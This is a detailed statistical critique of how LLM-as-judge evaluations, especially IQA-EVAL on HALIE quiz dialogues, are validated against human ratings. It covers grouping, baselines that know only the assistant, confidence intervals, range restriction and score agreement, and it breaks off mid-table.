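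Gao and colleagues ranked their 32 automatic evaluators using different groupings and correlation coefficients. Every change altered the ranking, and changing the grouping altered it more than changing the coefficient. Global grouping performed best on the same two tests where Pearson did. They also criticise some studies for not clearly describing the grouping they used.

System-level correlations tend to be higher than segment-level ones. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human translation ratings, found that segment-level correlations were generally much lower. This is expected, because averaging over hundreds of segments cancels out most of the disagreement about individual ones.

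High system-level correlations can also depend on a few systems that are much better or worse than the rest. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) examines a WMT result in which the leading measures correlated with human scores at up to 0.9 across a large group of translation systems, but much less strongly across only the best few. Developers usually choose among the best systems, so the lower correlation is often the relevant one.

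### Pairing two different conversations

When an LLM judge scores a human dialogue, it is at least scoring text that the worker also rated. But HALIE's workers gave one rating for the whole quiz, while the judge scores each conversation. A researcher must either compare the worker's rating with each of the judge's scores separately or average the judge's scores over the quiz.

Simulated dialogues pose a bigger problem, because the agent and the workers rated different conversations. To form pairs at all, a researcher has to match the scores by something the conversations have in common:

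- Matching by assistant gives three pairs.
- Matching by question gives 30 pairs, if the scores for the three assistants go into one average.
- Matching by question and assistant gives 90 pairs.
- Matching by worker gives one pair for each worker, with the agent's scores for the same assistant, and perhaps the same questions, on the other side.

Li and colleagues do not say which of these they did. Matching by question also requires a human score for each question, which HALIE doesn't have. One could substitute the average quiz rating from everyone who had help with that question. With about 85 workers per assistant and five assisted questions each, each average for one question and one assistant would include about 14 workers. But each worker's rating would also reflect four other questions, so we would learn little from the averages about the question itself.

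The published averages for the agents without personas may each cover 30 conversations. To two decimals, they are all multiples of 1/30, as they would be if the agents gave whole-number scores to 30 conversations. For GPT-4's helpfulness scores, 3.67 is 110/30, 2.30 is 69/30 and 2.10 is 63/30. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 30 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings fit the pattern. HALIE's pool also had 30 questions.

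The likeliest explanation is that each agent held one conversation per question with each assistant, or 90 in all. This is an inference from rounded numbers, and it doesn't fit well with Li and colleagues' description of averaging several runs. Averaging three runs, for example, would usually give multiples of 1/90. Readers can check this in the code, which Li and colleagues have released.

A correlation also depends on which people gave the ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers.

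### A judge that knows only the assistant

A researcher can match by worker and pool the ratings for all three assistants into one correlation. The result then depends partly on whether the judge scores good conversations higher than bad ones with the same assistant, and partly on whether it scores the better assistants higher.

DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, prove that replacing the scores with the differences between every possible pair of scores leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. With three groups of 85 workers, two thirds of those differences are between people who used different assistants. A pooled correlation therefore largely measures whether the judge can tell the assistants apart.

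A judge could score conversations without reading them by looking up which assistant the worker used and returning that assistant's average human rating. HALIE's averages and standard errors are enough to estimate how well those scores would correlate with the workers' ratings.

HALIE had 342 workers and four assistants, so about 85 people used each one. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings, so multiplying the squared standard error by 85 gives the variance, which measures how much people with the same assistant differed in their ratings.

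| Assistant | Average helpfulness | Standard error | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.60 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| TextBabbage | 3.84 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Davinci | 3.52 | 0.13 | 1.44 |

The average variance within an assistant, $W$, is 1.03. The variance between the three averages, $B$, is their summed squared deviations divided by three, or 0.205. The imaginary judge accounts for all of $B$ and none of $W$, so its correlation with the workers is

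$$r = \sqrt{\frac{B}{B+W}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.205}{0.205 + 1.03}} \approx 0.41$$

The estimate assumes that the groups were equal in size and that Lee and colleagues calculated the standard errors over workers. They very probably used workers, because calculating over the roughly 425 assisted questions per assistant would imply a standard deviation of about 2.7 for Davinci, and ratings from 1 to 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2. Group sizes matter less, and with 110 workers per assistant the estimate would be 0.37.

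Even without the exact averages, a judge that gave every TextDavinci conversation a 3, every TextBabbage conversation a 2 and every Davinci conversation a 1 would reach a correlation of 0.40. For fluency, a judge that scores conversations only by which assistant took part also gets about 0.4.

For comparison, when GPT-3.5 and Claude read the human dialogues, their correlations were 0.306 and 0.287 for helpfulness, and 0.424 and 0.281 for fluency. If those figures pool individual workers' ratings, three of the four are lower than a judge could get from the assistant's name alone, and the fourth is about the same. The models may still have learned something from the text, since they didn't know which assistant they were reading and a short exchange is a noisy sign of an assistant's general quality. But a correlation of 0.3 isn't evidence that they could tell which users of the same assistant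 were more satisfied. Testing that would require calculating the correlation separately for each assistant.

This baseline depends heavily on TextDavinci. With only TextBabbage and Davinci in the data, the correlation for the judge that knows the assistant would drop from 0.41 to about 0.14. A study of several current assistants with similar ratings would probably also have less variation between assistants, so its pooled correlations could be lower than IQA-EVAL's even with a better judge.

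Translation researchers use similar baselines deliberately. Perrella and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, designed "sentinel" metrics, which lack information that any proper measure would need. One receives only the sentence to be translated. It can learn that some sentences are harder to translate than others, but it gives every translation of the same sentence the same score.

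DiIanni and Deutsch included this sentinel among 26 measures of English-to-German translation. With global grouping, it correlated with human scores at 0.262 and ranked 13th, ahead of BLEU, a long-established measure that counts matching words, which correlated at 0.149. When they correlated the scores for each sentence separately and averaged the results, the sentinel's correlation was exactly 0. Real measures also changed rank, with one falling from 5th to 19th.

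Their own proposal calculates one correlation over only the differences between translations of the same sentence. The sentinel also gets 0 on this correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also groups these differences by pair of systems. This grouping is close to what a developer choosing between two assistants needs, since the decision depends on how the two differ on the same questions. HALIE's data can't be grouped this way directly, because no worker rated two assistants and no rating belongs to a single question.

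### What could produce 0.652

The same arithmetic narrows down what Li and colleagues might have done in the main experiment. A pooled correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = r_B\,\eta_x\eta_z + r_W\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_z^2)}$$

Here $r_B$ is the correlation between the agent's and the workers' average scores for each assistant, and $r_W$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each assistant's average from its scores. The share of variance between assistants is $\eta_x^2$ for the agent's scores and $\eta_z^2$ for the workers'. From the estimate above, $\eta_z^2$ is about 0.17.

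Suppose each pair contained one worker's rating. Even with $r_B = 1$ and the most favourable $\eta_x$, the total could be at most $\sqrt{\eta_z^2 + r_W^2(1-\eta_z^2)}$. For this to reach 0.652, $r_W$ would have to be at least 0.56. The agent would have to predict quite accurately which of two Davinci users was happier with Davinci, without having seen either user's conversation. The questions in each quiz might help it slightly, but hardly enough to reach an $r_W$ of 0.56.

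It is more plausible that the human side consisted of averages. If each of the 90 pairs used the average of about 14 workers' ratings, the variance within an assistant would shrink from 1.03 to about 0.07, provided that the questions themselves made no difference. The judge that knows only the assistant would then reach

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.205}{0.205+0.07}} \approx 0.86$$

A correlation of 0.652 would be unremarkable by that standard. The comparison isn't completely fair, because the imaginary judge gives each assistant the same score in every conversation, while the agent's scores vary. If Li and colleagues instead averaged over assistants and computed the correlation across 30 questions, the imaginary judge would give every question the same score and its correlation would be undefined. A correlation of 0.652 would then be real evidence that the agent's scores reflected which questions the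 assistants handled well.

Claude's correlation for helpfulness fell by 55 percent from simulated to human dialogues, and GPT-3.5's fell by 51 percent. Moving from averages of 14 ratings to single ratings cuts the imaginary judge's correlation by about half, from 0.86 to 0.41. So if Li and colleagues used averages for simulated dialogues and single ratings for human ones, the change of unit could explain nearly all of the drop in helpfulness, and we wouldn't need to suppose that models judge human conversations by different criteria. This explanation fits GPT-3.5's correlation for fluency less well, because it fell by only 19 percent. We can't choose between the explanations without knowing the units.

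### Why "overall" can be lower than both parts

Pooling helpfulness and fluency scores could explain why the overall correlations for GPT-3.5 and, very slightly, Claude are lower than both of their parts.

Suppose workers score three dialogues 3, 4 and 5 for both helpfulness and fluency. The agent scores them 1, 2 and 3 for helpfulness, and 3, 4 and 5 for fluency. When computed separately for each quality, the correlation is 1.

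With all six pairs in one list, the products of the deviations add up to 4, and the squared deviations add up to 4 for the workers and 10 for the agent. The correlation is 4 divided by the square root of 40, or 0.63. The agent's lower helpfulness scores did not lower the correlation when helpfulness had its own average, but in the combined list they count as disagreement.

GPT-4 differed from the workers in this way, scoring TextDavinci almost a full point lower than they did for helpfulness and 0.42 higher for fluency. Pooling can also raise a correlation if the agent and the workers both score fluency higher than helpfulness, even if they disagree about every dialogue. Li and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the overall figure, so it is safer to rely on the separate figures for helpfulness and fluency.

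### How precise the correlations are

The number of pairs also determines how far a correlation might be off by chance. The usual method for estimating this is Fisher's transformation, which turns *r* into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For GPT-4's helpfulness correlation of 0.652, $z$ is 0.779. With 30 pairs, the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of 27, or 0.192. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.402 to 1.156. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.38 and 0.82.

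| Unit | Pairs | 95% interval for r = 0.652 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 3 | None, since the formula divides by zero |
| Question | 30 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
| Question and assistant | 90 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Worker | 331 | 0.59 to 0.71 |

The last row uses the number of workers that Li and colleagues give. That number is hard to reconcile with HALIE, where three of four equal groups would contain about 257 people.

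The intervals assume that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful for the 30 and 90 pairs because the same worker's rating would count towards about five questions. Treating each conversation in a quiz as a separate pair would be worse, because it would make the sample look about five times as large without adding any human ratings.

For human dialogues, GPT-3.5's helpfulness correlation of 0.306 would have an interval from 0.19 to 0.41 if computed over 255 workers. The baseline based only on which assistant was used is at the very top of that range, so GPT-3.5 may have done about as well as the baseline or considerably worse.

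Some recent studies do report intervals. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small open models with human raters and found correlations of 0.275 for LLaMA-3-8B (interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5-7B (0.178 to 0.491). The intervals come from recalculating the correlation on many random resamples of the data. They overlap so much that the difference of 0.065 is weak evidence that the Qwen model is the better judge.

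Several differences in IQA-EVAL are smaller than that. Fisher's transformation also gives the number of pairs each of two correlations would need for their difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

| Comparison | Correlations | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with and without the Expert persona, fluency | 0.787 and 0.523 | 36 |
| Claude on simulated and human dialogues, helpfulness | 0.640 and 0.287 | 39 |
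| GPT-3.5 on simulated and human dialogues, helpfulness | 0.621 and 0.306 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 with and without the Expert persona, helpfulness | 0.756 and 0.621 | 117 |
| GPT-3.5 on simulated and human dialogues, fluency | 0.523 and 0.424 | 473 |
| GPT-4 on helpfulness and fluency | 0.652 and 0.591 | 778 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, helpfulness | 0.652 and 0.621 | About 2,800 |

These numbers were calculated as if the two correlations in each row were independent. In most rows, the two correlations share human ratings. A test that accounted for this could often use fewer pairs, but it would require the individual scores.

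With 30 pairs, none of the differences would pass this test. With 90, the Expert persona's gain in fluency and both drops in helpfulness would pass, but the persona's gain in helpfulness would fall somewhat short. Even 331 pairs would not be enough to establish that GPT-4 matches the workers better than GPT-3.5 does, or that it matches them better on helpfulness than on fluency. However, all three agents had higher correlations for helpfulness than for fluency, which is some evidence of a real difference. It is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide, because all three agents are compared with the same human ratings.

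## Why agreement differs between helpfulness and fluency

In IQA-EVAL, whether the agents agree with workers more on helpfulness or on fluency depends on the setting. The agents without personas agree more on helpfulness when they hold their own conversations, and so do three of the four persona mixes. On human dialogues, GPT-3.5 agrees more on fluency, and Claude agrees about equally on both. Agreement is also higher on fluency with the Expert persona.

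Li and colleagues also tried the Expert persona in 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the runs, and fluency had a higher correlation than helpfulness every time. Fluency was also slightly higher (0.786 against 0.778) when they compared an agent using only the Expert persona with only the expert workers. All these results come from GPT-3.5 and overlapping human ratings, so they are closer to one independent finding than to six. Still, they make it unlikely that either quality is always easier for a model to judge.

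### What the two questions ask

Lee and colleagues class both ratings as first-person judgments of quality, but fluency is about the assistant's output, while helpfulness is about the process of working with it. A judge can rate fluency from the replies alone, but helpfulness "compared to not having access" also depends on how the user would have done without the assistant.

A fluent false answer should get very different scores for the two qualities. In one of HALIE's examples of misinformation, TextBabbage was asked who won the 2018 World Cup and replied "The United States", when France had won. The fluency question doesn't mention truth, so this reply deserves a high score for fluency. It deserves the lowest score for helpfulness, because a user who believed it would be worse off than one with no assistant. The helpfulness scale has no step for harm, so a 1 covers both useless and misleading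 replies. But a user who never finds out that the answer was wrong has no reason to give it a 1.

The difference reverses when an answer is clumsy but decisive. Suppose a worker asks why current travels faster through muscle than through fat, and the assistant writes "muscle more water so current go fast". The reply is very helpful because the worker can pick the right option at once. Its fluency is harder to score, because the survey question is how "clear (or fluent)" the responses were, and this one is clear but not fluent. One worker might give it a 4 for its meaning and another a 2 for its grammar. A polished paragraph that never gets to the point would be easier to score for fluency than for helpfulness.

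The comparison with having no assistant matters most when the assistant gives a correct answer that the user already knew. A rater who takes the helpfulness question literally would then give a low score, because the assistant changed nothing. But many people would value the confirmation, and some would give the answer a 5.

Workers in the survey were supposed to rate helpfulness "independent of its fluency", but it is doubtful that they managed to. Across HALIE's four assistants, average helpfulness correlates at 0.97 with average fluency and at 0.85 with accuracy. With only four assistants, the difference between these correlations means little, and a better model may simply be better in every respect. Still, an agent could get a respectable correlation for helpfulness, at least across assistants, by scoring how well the replies were written.

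### The answer key in the scoring prompt

Li and colleagues print the full scoring prompt in an appendix. For each quiz question, it lists the question, the correct answer, the conversation and the answer the user chose. Workers had no answer key when they took the quiz.

According to the appendix, Li and colleagues also combined all of a worker's conversations and sent them to the judge together, whereas their main text describes scoring a single interaction. So for human dialogues, the judge probably gave one helpfulness score and one fluency score per quiz, as the worker did, and each data point in the correlation probably represents one worker. That would make a judge given only the assistant's identity a fair comparison. Neither model reached that judge's estimated correlation of 0.41 for helpfulness.

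The judge may even have seen the half of the quiz that workers answered without help. Li and colleagues count 3,641 interactions from 331 workers, which is exactly 11 each, the length of a full quiz with its attention check. If the prompt included all 11 questions, the judge could compare the worker's answers with and without help, which it could not do for the simulated dialogues.

An answer key should help a judge predict helpfulness ratings if workers found accurate assistants helpful. Average accuracy and helpfulness correlate at 0.99 across TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci. Including Jumbo would lower the correlation to 0.85, because its low helpfulness rating didn't reflect its users' accuracy. Leaving Jumbo out therefore favoured a judge that relied on the key.

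But the key can't be enough by itself. The prompt for human dialogues also included it, and the helpfulness correlations there were only about 0.3. The key could even lower the correlation, since a judge with the key would penalise false answers that the worker had believed.

GPT-3.5 may also have made little use of the key. In one test it asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 500 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions. It gave Llama 2 an average helpfulness score of 4.96, the highest of the five assistants in that test. Llama 2's accuracy was 52 percent. If the scores were whole numbers, at most 22 conversations could have scored below 5, so more than 200 conversations with a wrong answer must have received full marks. Some of those answers may be defensible, because ambiguous questions have several plausible answers, but surely not all of them are.

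On the same collection, GPT-3.5 answered 62 percent of questions correctly without an assistant. By that comparison, access to Llama 2 made its answers worse. The same happened with Davinci on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 got 43 percent right alone and 32 percent with Davinci, yet it rated Davinci 4.27 for helpfulness. The two conditions used different prompts, which may explain some of the drop. Still, the helpfulness scores seem to reflect how the replies read more than whether GPT-3.5 did better with an assistant than without one.

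GPT-4 had a different problem. It had too much knowledge to be a typical user of these assistants. On the HALIE questions, it got 87 percent right with TextDavinci, 83 percent with TextBabbage and 67 percent with Davinci, while the workers got 69, 52 and 48 percent. The gap was widest with TextBabbage, at 31 percentage points, so much of GPT-4's accuracy there presumably came from its own knowledge. That left less for the assistant to contribute, which may explain why GPT-4 rated TextBabbage's helpfulness at 2.30, against the workers' 3.84. Li and colleagues attribute such low scores to inaccurate and repetitive replies, and both explanations could be true.

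GPT-4's knowledge doesn't seem to have lowered its correlation, though. Claude's accuracy was close to the workers', at 67, 53 and 57 percent, and its correlation for helpfulness was almost the same as GPT-4's. If an agent's knowledge lowers every assistant's score by about the same amount, *r* stays about the same. It would lower *r* only if the reduction varied from question to question in a way that the workers' ratings did not.

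### Rating one's own conversation

A worker knows things that the transcript doesn't show, such as which answer they were leaning towards and whether they believed the reply. This knowledge should affect ratings of helpfulness more than ratings of fluency. HALIE's crossword task shows how misleading the worker's own impression can be.

Lee and colleagues recruited 350 workers and divided them among four assistants and five puzzles. They asked each worker to spend at least half an hour on a puzzle, messaging the assistant whenever they liked. In a survey afterwards, the workers rated how helpful the assistant had been for solving the puzzle, independent of its fluency.

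| Assistant | Helpfulness (1–5) | Fluency (1–5) | Correct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 3.65 | 63% |
| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 3.14 | 47% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 2.26 | 55% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 2.30 | 56% |

TextBabbage's users filled in the fewest correct letters but rated their assistant second for both helpfulness and fluency. Workers rated TextDavinci significantly more helpful than the other assistants, yet its users had significantly more correct letters on only one of the five puzzles. On another puzzle, the users of both instruction-tuned models, TextDavinci and TextBabbage, did worse than the rest. These are comparisons between assistants, so they don't show how the same people would have done with no help.

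Across the four assistants, average helpfulness correlates at 0.88 with fluency and at 0.65 with correct letters. This fits Lee and colleagues' suggestion that users mistook confident errors for help, but four assistants are too few to establish it. TextDavinci's errors also depended on how the question was worded. When asked which vice president had resigned, it named Richard Nixon, who resigned as president. When the question mentioned that there were two, it named Nixon again along with Spiro Agnew, who did resign as vice president. A user who asked only the first question would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

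This complicates the use of *r* as a measure of a judge's quality. A judge that detects false answers will rate them differently from users who believed them, which will lower its correlation for helpfulness. A judge that misses the same errors may correlate better. The second judge is preferable for predicting what users think of an assistant, but a poor choice for finding out whether the assistant helps them.

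*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared users' own ratings of health coaching agents with outside assessments. In the study, 31 people each talked with five agents and rated them, and health experts and a language model then assessed the 155 conversations. The researchers found "significant misalignment" between these evaluations. The model agreed reasonably well with users on objective questions and poorly on subjective ones. Helpfulness in a quiz is somewhere in between, since whether the answer was right is objective but how much the assistant contributed is partly a matter of opinion.

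Human outsiders have similar trouble. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people reported in their own posts with labels from human readers and language models. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0 and 0.45 for both human readers and models, and the models did better on most emotions. The study used posts rather than dialogues, and emotions are more private than the usefulness of a quiz answer. But the result suggests that some of the disagreement between a judge and a worker comes from reading someone else's conversation and would remain even with a better model.

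Giving the evaluation agent the user's private knowledge may help. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. A language model plays a user whose need it knows in full, then rates its own satisfaction. Its ratings separated successful outcomes from failures better than those of an external judge and two human annotators, who rated the same outcomes without taking part in the conversation. IQA-EVAL's agent has a similar advantage in its own conversations, but it has to match the ratings of workers who held other conversations.

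First-person ratings may not represent the user's own opinion well. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people about a chatbot they had just used. Their explicit ratings were much more lenient than the opinions in their interviews, and the two correlated only weakly. If HALIE's workers were similar, a judge could infer their experience correctly from the text and still give a different rating than they did.

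### Clear or fluent

When workers rated how "clear (or fluent)" the models were in HALIE's quizzes, clarity may have mattered more to them than fluency. Davinci's rating was more than a full point below TextDavinci's. But the same four models were almost equal in HALIE's social-dialogue task, where workers chatted with them about everyday situations and the fluency question asked only which responses did not sound human. The share of responses that sounded human was 93 percent for TextDavinci, 92 for Davinci, 90 for TextBabbage and 89 for Jumbo.

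Davinci apparently wrote natural sentences that often failed as answers, and workers in the quizzes marked it down for being unclear. The tasks differ in other ways, including the example dialogues in the social chatbots' prompts, so this is only an indication. It would explain why GPT-3.5, without a persona, wrongly scored Davinci's fluency (3.97) above TextBabbage's (3.67), since a judge that looked mainly at the quality of the language could easily rank them in that order.

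The Expert persona corrected the order, possibly because its scoring prompt says the assistant should give "straightforward, informative, and in-depth answers", which directs the judge towards content. If so, the Clarity-Seeker persona should have worked at least as well, since its prompt calls for precise information. But with that persona, GPT-3.5 still placed Davinci slightly above TextBabbage, at 3.94 against 3.85, and the fluency correlation reached only 0.676. The wording of the prompt clearly affects the fluency scores, but directing the judge to clarity rather than grammar does not fully explain the effect.

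### Scores near the top of the scale

Agreement on fluency also becomes harder to measure as assistants improve, because their scores cluster near 5. Li and colleagues tested assistants newer than HALIE's, including GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, average fluency scores were between 4.88 and 4.99 on HotpotQA and between 4.66 and 4.97 on AmbigQA. In a further test with GPT-4 and Claude as agents, every average was between 4.87 and 5.00. If nearly every conversation gets a 5, there is little variation from which to calculate *r*.

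Statisticians call the effect range restriction. Let $r$ be the correlation over a varied set of dialogues. In a narrower set, let $u$ be the standard deviation of the judge's scores as a fraction of what it was before. If the straight line relating the two raters stays the same, and so does the scatter of the human scores around it, the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

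The formula comes from splitting the variance of the human scores into two parts. In the varied set, the line accounts for a share $r^2$ and the scatter around it for the remaining $1 - r^2$. Narrowing the spread of the judge's scores shrinks the line's part to $u^2 r^2$ and leaves the scatter's part unchanged. The new correlation is the square root of the line's share of the new total, $u^2 r^2 + 1 - r^2$.

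Suppose that $r$ is 0.65 and the spread shrinks to 30 percent. Then

$$r' = \frac{0.3 \times 0.65}{\sqrt{1 - 0.4225 + 0.09 \times 0.4225}} = \frac{0.195}{0.785} \approx 0.25$$

| Remaining spread | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.65 |
| 75% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 |

The judge's typical error in predicting a human score is the same in the last row as in the first, but the dialogues in the last row are so similar that errors of that size hide the differences between them.

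However, range restriction is a poor explanation for fluency's lower correlations in the original experiment. The workers' average scores for the three assistants had a variance of about 0.21 for both qualities, and GPT-4's averages were spread more widely for fluency (3.03 to 4.77) than for helpfulness (2.10 to 3.67). The range may have been somewhat restricted among conversations with the same assistant. The margins beside GPT-3.5's scores are 0.05 to 0.08 for fluency and 0.06 to 0.13 for helpfulness. If they are standard errors, its fluency scores varied less between conversations than its helpfulness scores did.

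*EmplifAI*, a Japanese study by She, Pereira and colleagues (2026), had several models write short dialogues between a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. The judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 100 dialogues from each model on seven qualities from 1 to 5, and its scores reached the top of the scale. Three crowdworkers also rated each dialogue, and the researchers averaged their scores.

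Gemini's fluency scores had a correlation with the crowdworkers' of 0.64 on dialogues by a DeepSeek model, 0.53 and 0.52 on those by two smaller models, and 0.15 on those by an OpenAI model that the study calls GPT-o3-pro. Gemini gave the OpenAI model an average fluency score of 4.97, so at most three of its 100 dialogues scored below 5. For three other qualities, Gemini gave all 100 dialogues a 5, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation.

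The formula can account for a fall of this size. If the three missing points came from three dialogues that each scored 4, the standard deviation of Gemini's scores was 0.17. A correlation of 0.64 would then drop to 0.15 if the standard deviation for the DeepSeek dialogues was about 0.94, which is plausible for scores that average 4.11.

Gemini gave every one of the OpenAI model's dialogues a 5, but the crowdworkers gave the model 4.57 for fluency and only 3.87 for the sense of security it offered the patient. She and colleagues looked at the dialogues with the largest disagreements. Gemini had rewarded politeness, accuracy and constructive advice, while the crowdworkers wanted the supporter to acknowledge the patient's feelings before trying to fix anything. The dialogues differed in ways that mattered to people but that Gemini's scores didn't reflect. This is a fault in the judge, unlike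 pure range restriction, where the dialogues really are alike. A finer scale or a stricter prompt might spread out the judge's scores, but neither can create differences between equally good assistants.

The choice of evaluation agent can also determine whether helpfulness scores reach the top of the scale. Li and colleagues tested four assistants on Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had asked about Wikipedia topics, once with Claude-3 as the agent and once with GPT-4.

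| Assistant | Helpfulness: Claude-3 | Helpfulness: GPT-4 | Fluency: Claude-3 | Fluency: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.86 | 4.12 | 4.88 | 5.00 |
| Claude | 4.88 | 4.02 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 | 4.90 | 3.20 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| Zephyr | 4.84 | 3.30 | 4.90 | 4.86 |

Both agents rated every assistant near 5 for fluency. For helpfulness, Claude-3's averages are within 0.06 of each other, while GPT-4's span almost a full point. Claude-3 rated Llama 2 the most helpful of the four assistants, and GPT-4 rated it the least helpful. The two agents' helpfulness scores correlate at -0.11 across the assistants, which is close to no relation.

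GPT-4's helpfulness scores correlated with accuracy in its own conversations at 0.94, compared with 0.30 for Claude-3 in its own. GPT-4's scores may have depended more on whether the answers were right, but four assistants are too few to support much of a conclusion. No human ratings exist for these conversations, so we don't know which model's scores would have matched people's better.

### Results for other qualities and other dialogues

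G-Eval, the 2023 method that inspired IQA-EVAL's scoring stage, already scored dialogues one quality at a time. It had GPT models rate replies from Topical-Chat, a collection of human conversations, for qualities such as naturalness and engagingness. Studies from 2026 do the same with newer models. None of the studies below asks raters to compare having an assistant with having none, so they can't settle the question for helpfulness, but they do show how much correlations can vary between qualities.

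The largest differences come from dialogues about feelings and conduct. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (*Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, 2026) had chatbots talk with simulated users who grew more hostile or tried to justify bad behaviour. GPT-4o scored the dialogues, and three trained annotators rated 70 of them using the same criteria. *StoryMI* (2026) tested judges on model-written therapy conversations. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, 2026) had models predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation, and compared scores from several judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, with human annotations of 50 samples.

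| Study | Higher correlations | Lower correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (Spearman) | Empathy 0.65, respectful tone 0.54 | Specificity and engagement 0.38, ethical guidance 0.34 |
| *StoryMI* | Progress 0.36, depth 0.33 | Coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to the therapy method, all within 0.10 of zero |
| Gandhi and colleagues (Claude Opus 4.5) | Similarity of meaning and completeness of information, both above 0.5 | Style 0.35, intentionality 0.34 |

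Empathy has the highest correlation in one study and almost none in another, so the name of a quality is a poor guide to how well a judge will score it. Naturalness and style, the qualities closest to fluency, are in the lower group in both studies that include them. For similarity and completeness, the judge could check the predicted reply against what the person had really said, much as IQA-EVAL's agent could check an answer against the key when scoring helpfulness. This fits the idea that a reference makes a quality easier to score, although Gandhi and colleagues did not test the judge without one.

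Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain these gaps. In Deng and colleagues' study of hostile users, the annotators were about equally consistent on all four qualities, with reliability coefficients from 0.68 to 0.72. Reliability was slightly higher for ethical guidance (0.688) than for respectful tone (0.675), where GPT-4o did much better, although they advise caution about ethical judgments partly because, they say, human agreement on them is lower. The human raters in *StoryMI* also agreed well on adherence to the therapy method, with a kappa of 0.79, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with theirs.

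Agreement on fluency isn't always low. In the Japanese study, the average correlation for fluency is 0.56 when the OpenAI model is excluded and the other three are averaged. The seven qualities range from 0.54 to 0.63, so fluency differs little from the rest. The study's rubric defined fluency as natural and grammatically accurate Japanese and didn't include clarity, which may have helped the judge and the crowdworkers rate the same thing.

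Other studies found high correlations with little difference between qualities. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports correlations of 0.884 for factuality and 0.861 for fluency on 100 model-written answers, which people and the judge scored with the same rubric. These were single answers, not dialogues. The Spearman correlations differ more, at 0.855 for factuality and 0.753 for fluency. Average fluency scores were above 4.3 for both people and the judge, so many answers probably tied near the top, where small disagreements can change the ranks considerably. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also found very high correlations, with no clear distinction between its categories.

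The qualities on which a judge agrees most closely with humans can also depend on the judge. *MultiTalk* (2026) tested five speech models in conversations with several people and compared two judges with human scores on 100 samples. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the Spearman correlation was highest for how well a model performed its assigned role in a meeting (0.888) and lowest for general qualities such as clarity and relevance (0.845). With Qwen3.5-27B, role performance had the lowest correlation (0.734), below the general qualities (0.761). Both judges scored the same samples and were compared with the same human ratings, so the reversal must come from the judges or from chance.

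## The difference between correlating with human scores and matching them

A judge that scores every dialogue exactly one point below the human raters has a Pearson correlation of 1 with them. So does a judge that gives 4, 3.5 and 3 where the raters give 5, 4 and 3. Pearson's *r* is 1 whenever the judge's score is $a + bx$, where $x$ is the human score and $b$ is positive. Shifting or rescaling the scores in this way doesn't change the Spearman or Kendall correlation either.

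Score agreement means that the two sets of scores are close in value. Two simple measures of it are the mean absolute error and the signed bias. With $x_i$ as the human score and $y_i$ as the judge's,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - x_i|, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - x_i)$$

The mean absolute difference between the judge's scores and human scores gives the size of a typical error. The mean signed difference shows whether the judge scores higher or lower than humans overall, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

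*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports both correlation and error for its two small judges, which scored answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B was off by 27.7 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B by 18.6. Both scored answers too high, by an average of 23.0 and 9.5 points respectively. The 95 percent intervals for their errors (25.7 to 29.9 and 17.0 to 20.5) don't overlap, while those for their correlations do, so Qwen's scores are clearly closer to the human ones even if it is no better at telling good answers from bad.

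Running LLaMA again would not have revealed that its scores were too high, because it gave 97 percent of the answers the same score all three times. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Correlation* that machine errors tend to be systematic in this way, and that the usual measures of agreement between human raters were not designed to detect such errors.

### The average scores in IQA-EVAL

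Li and colleagues report correlations but no measure of score agreement. Their published averages are enough for a rough comparison on helpfulness.

| Rater | TextDavinci | TextBabbage | Davinci | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 4.60 | 3.84 | 3.52 | – |
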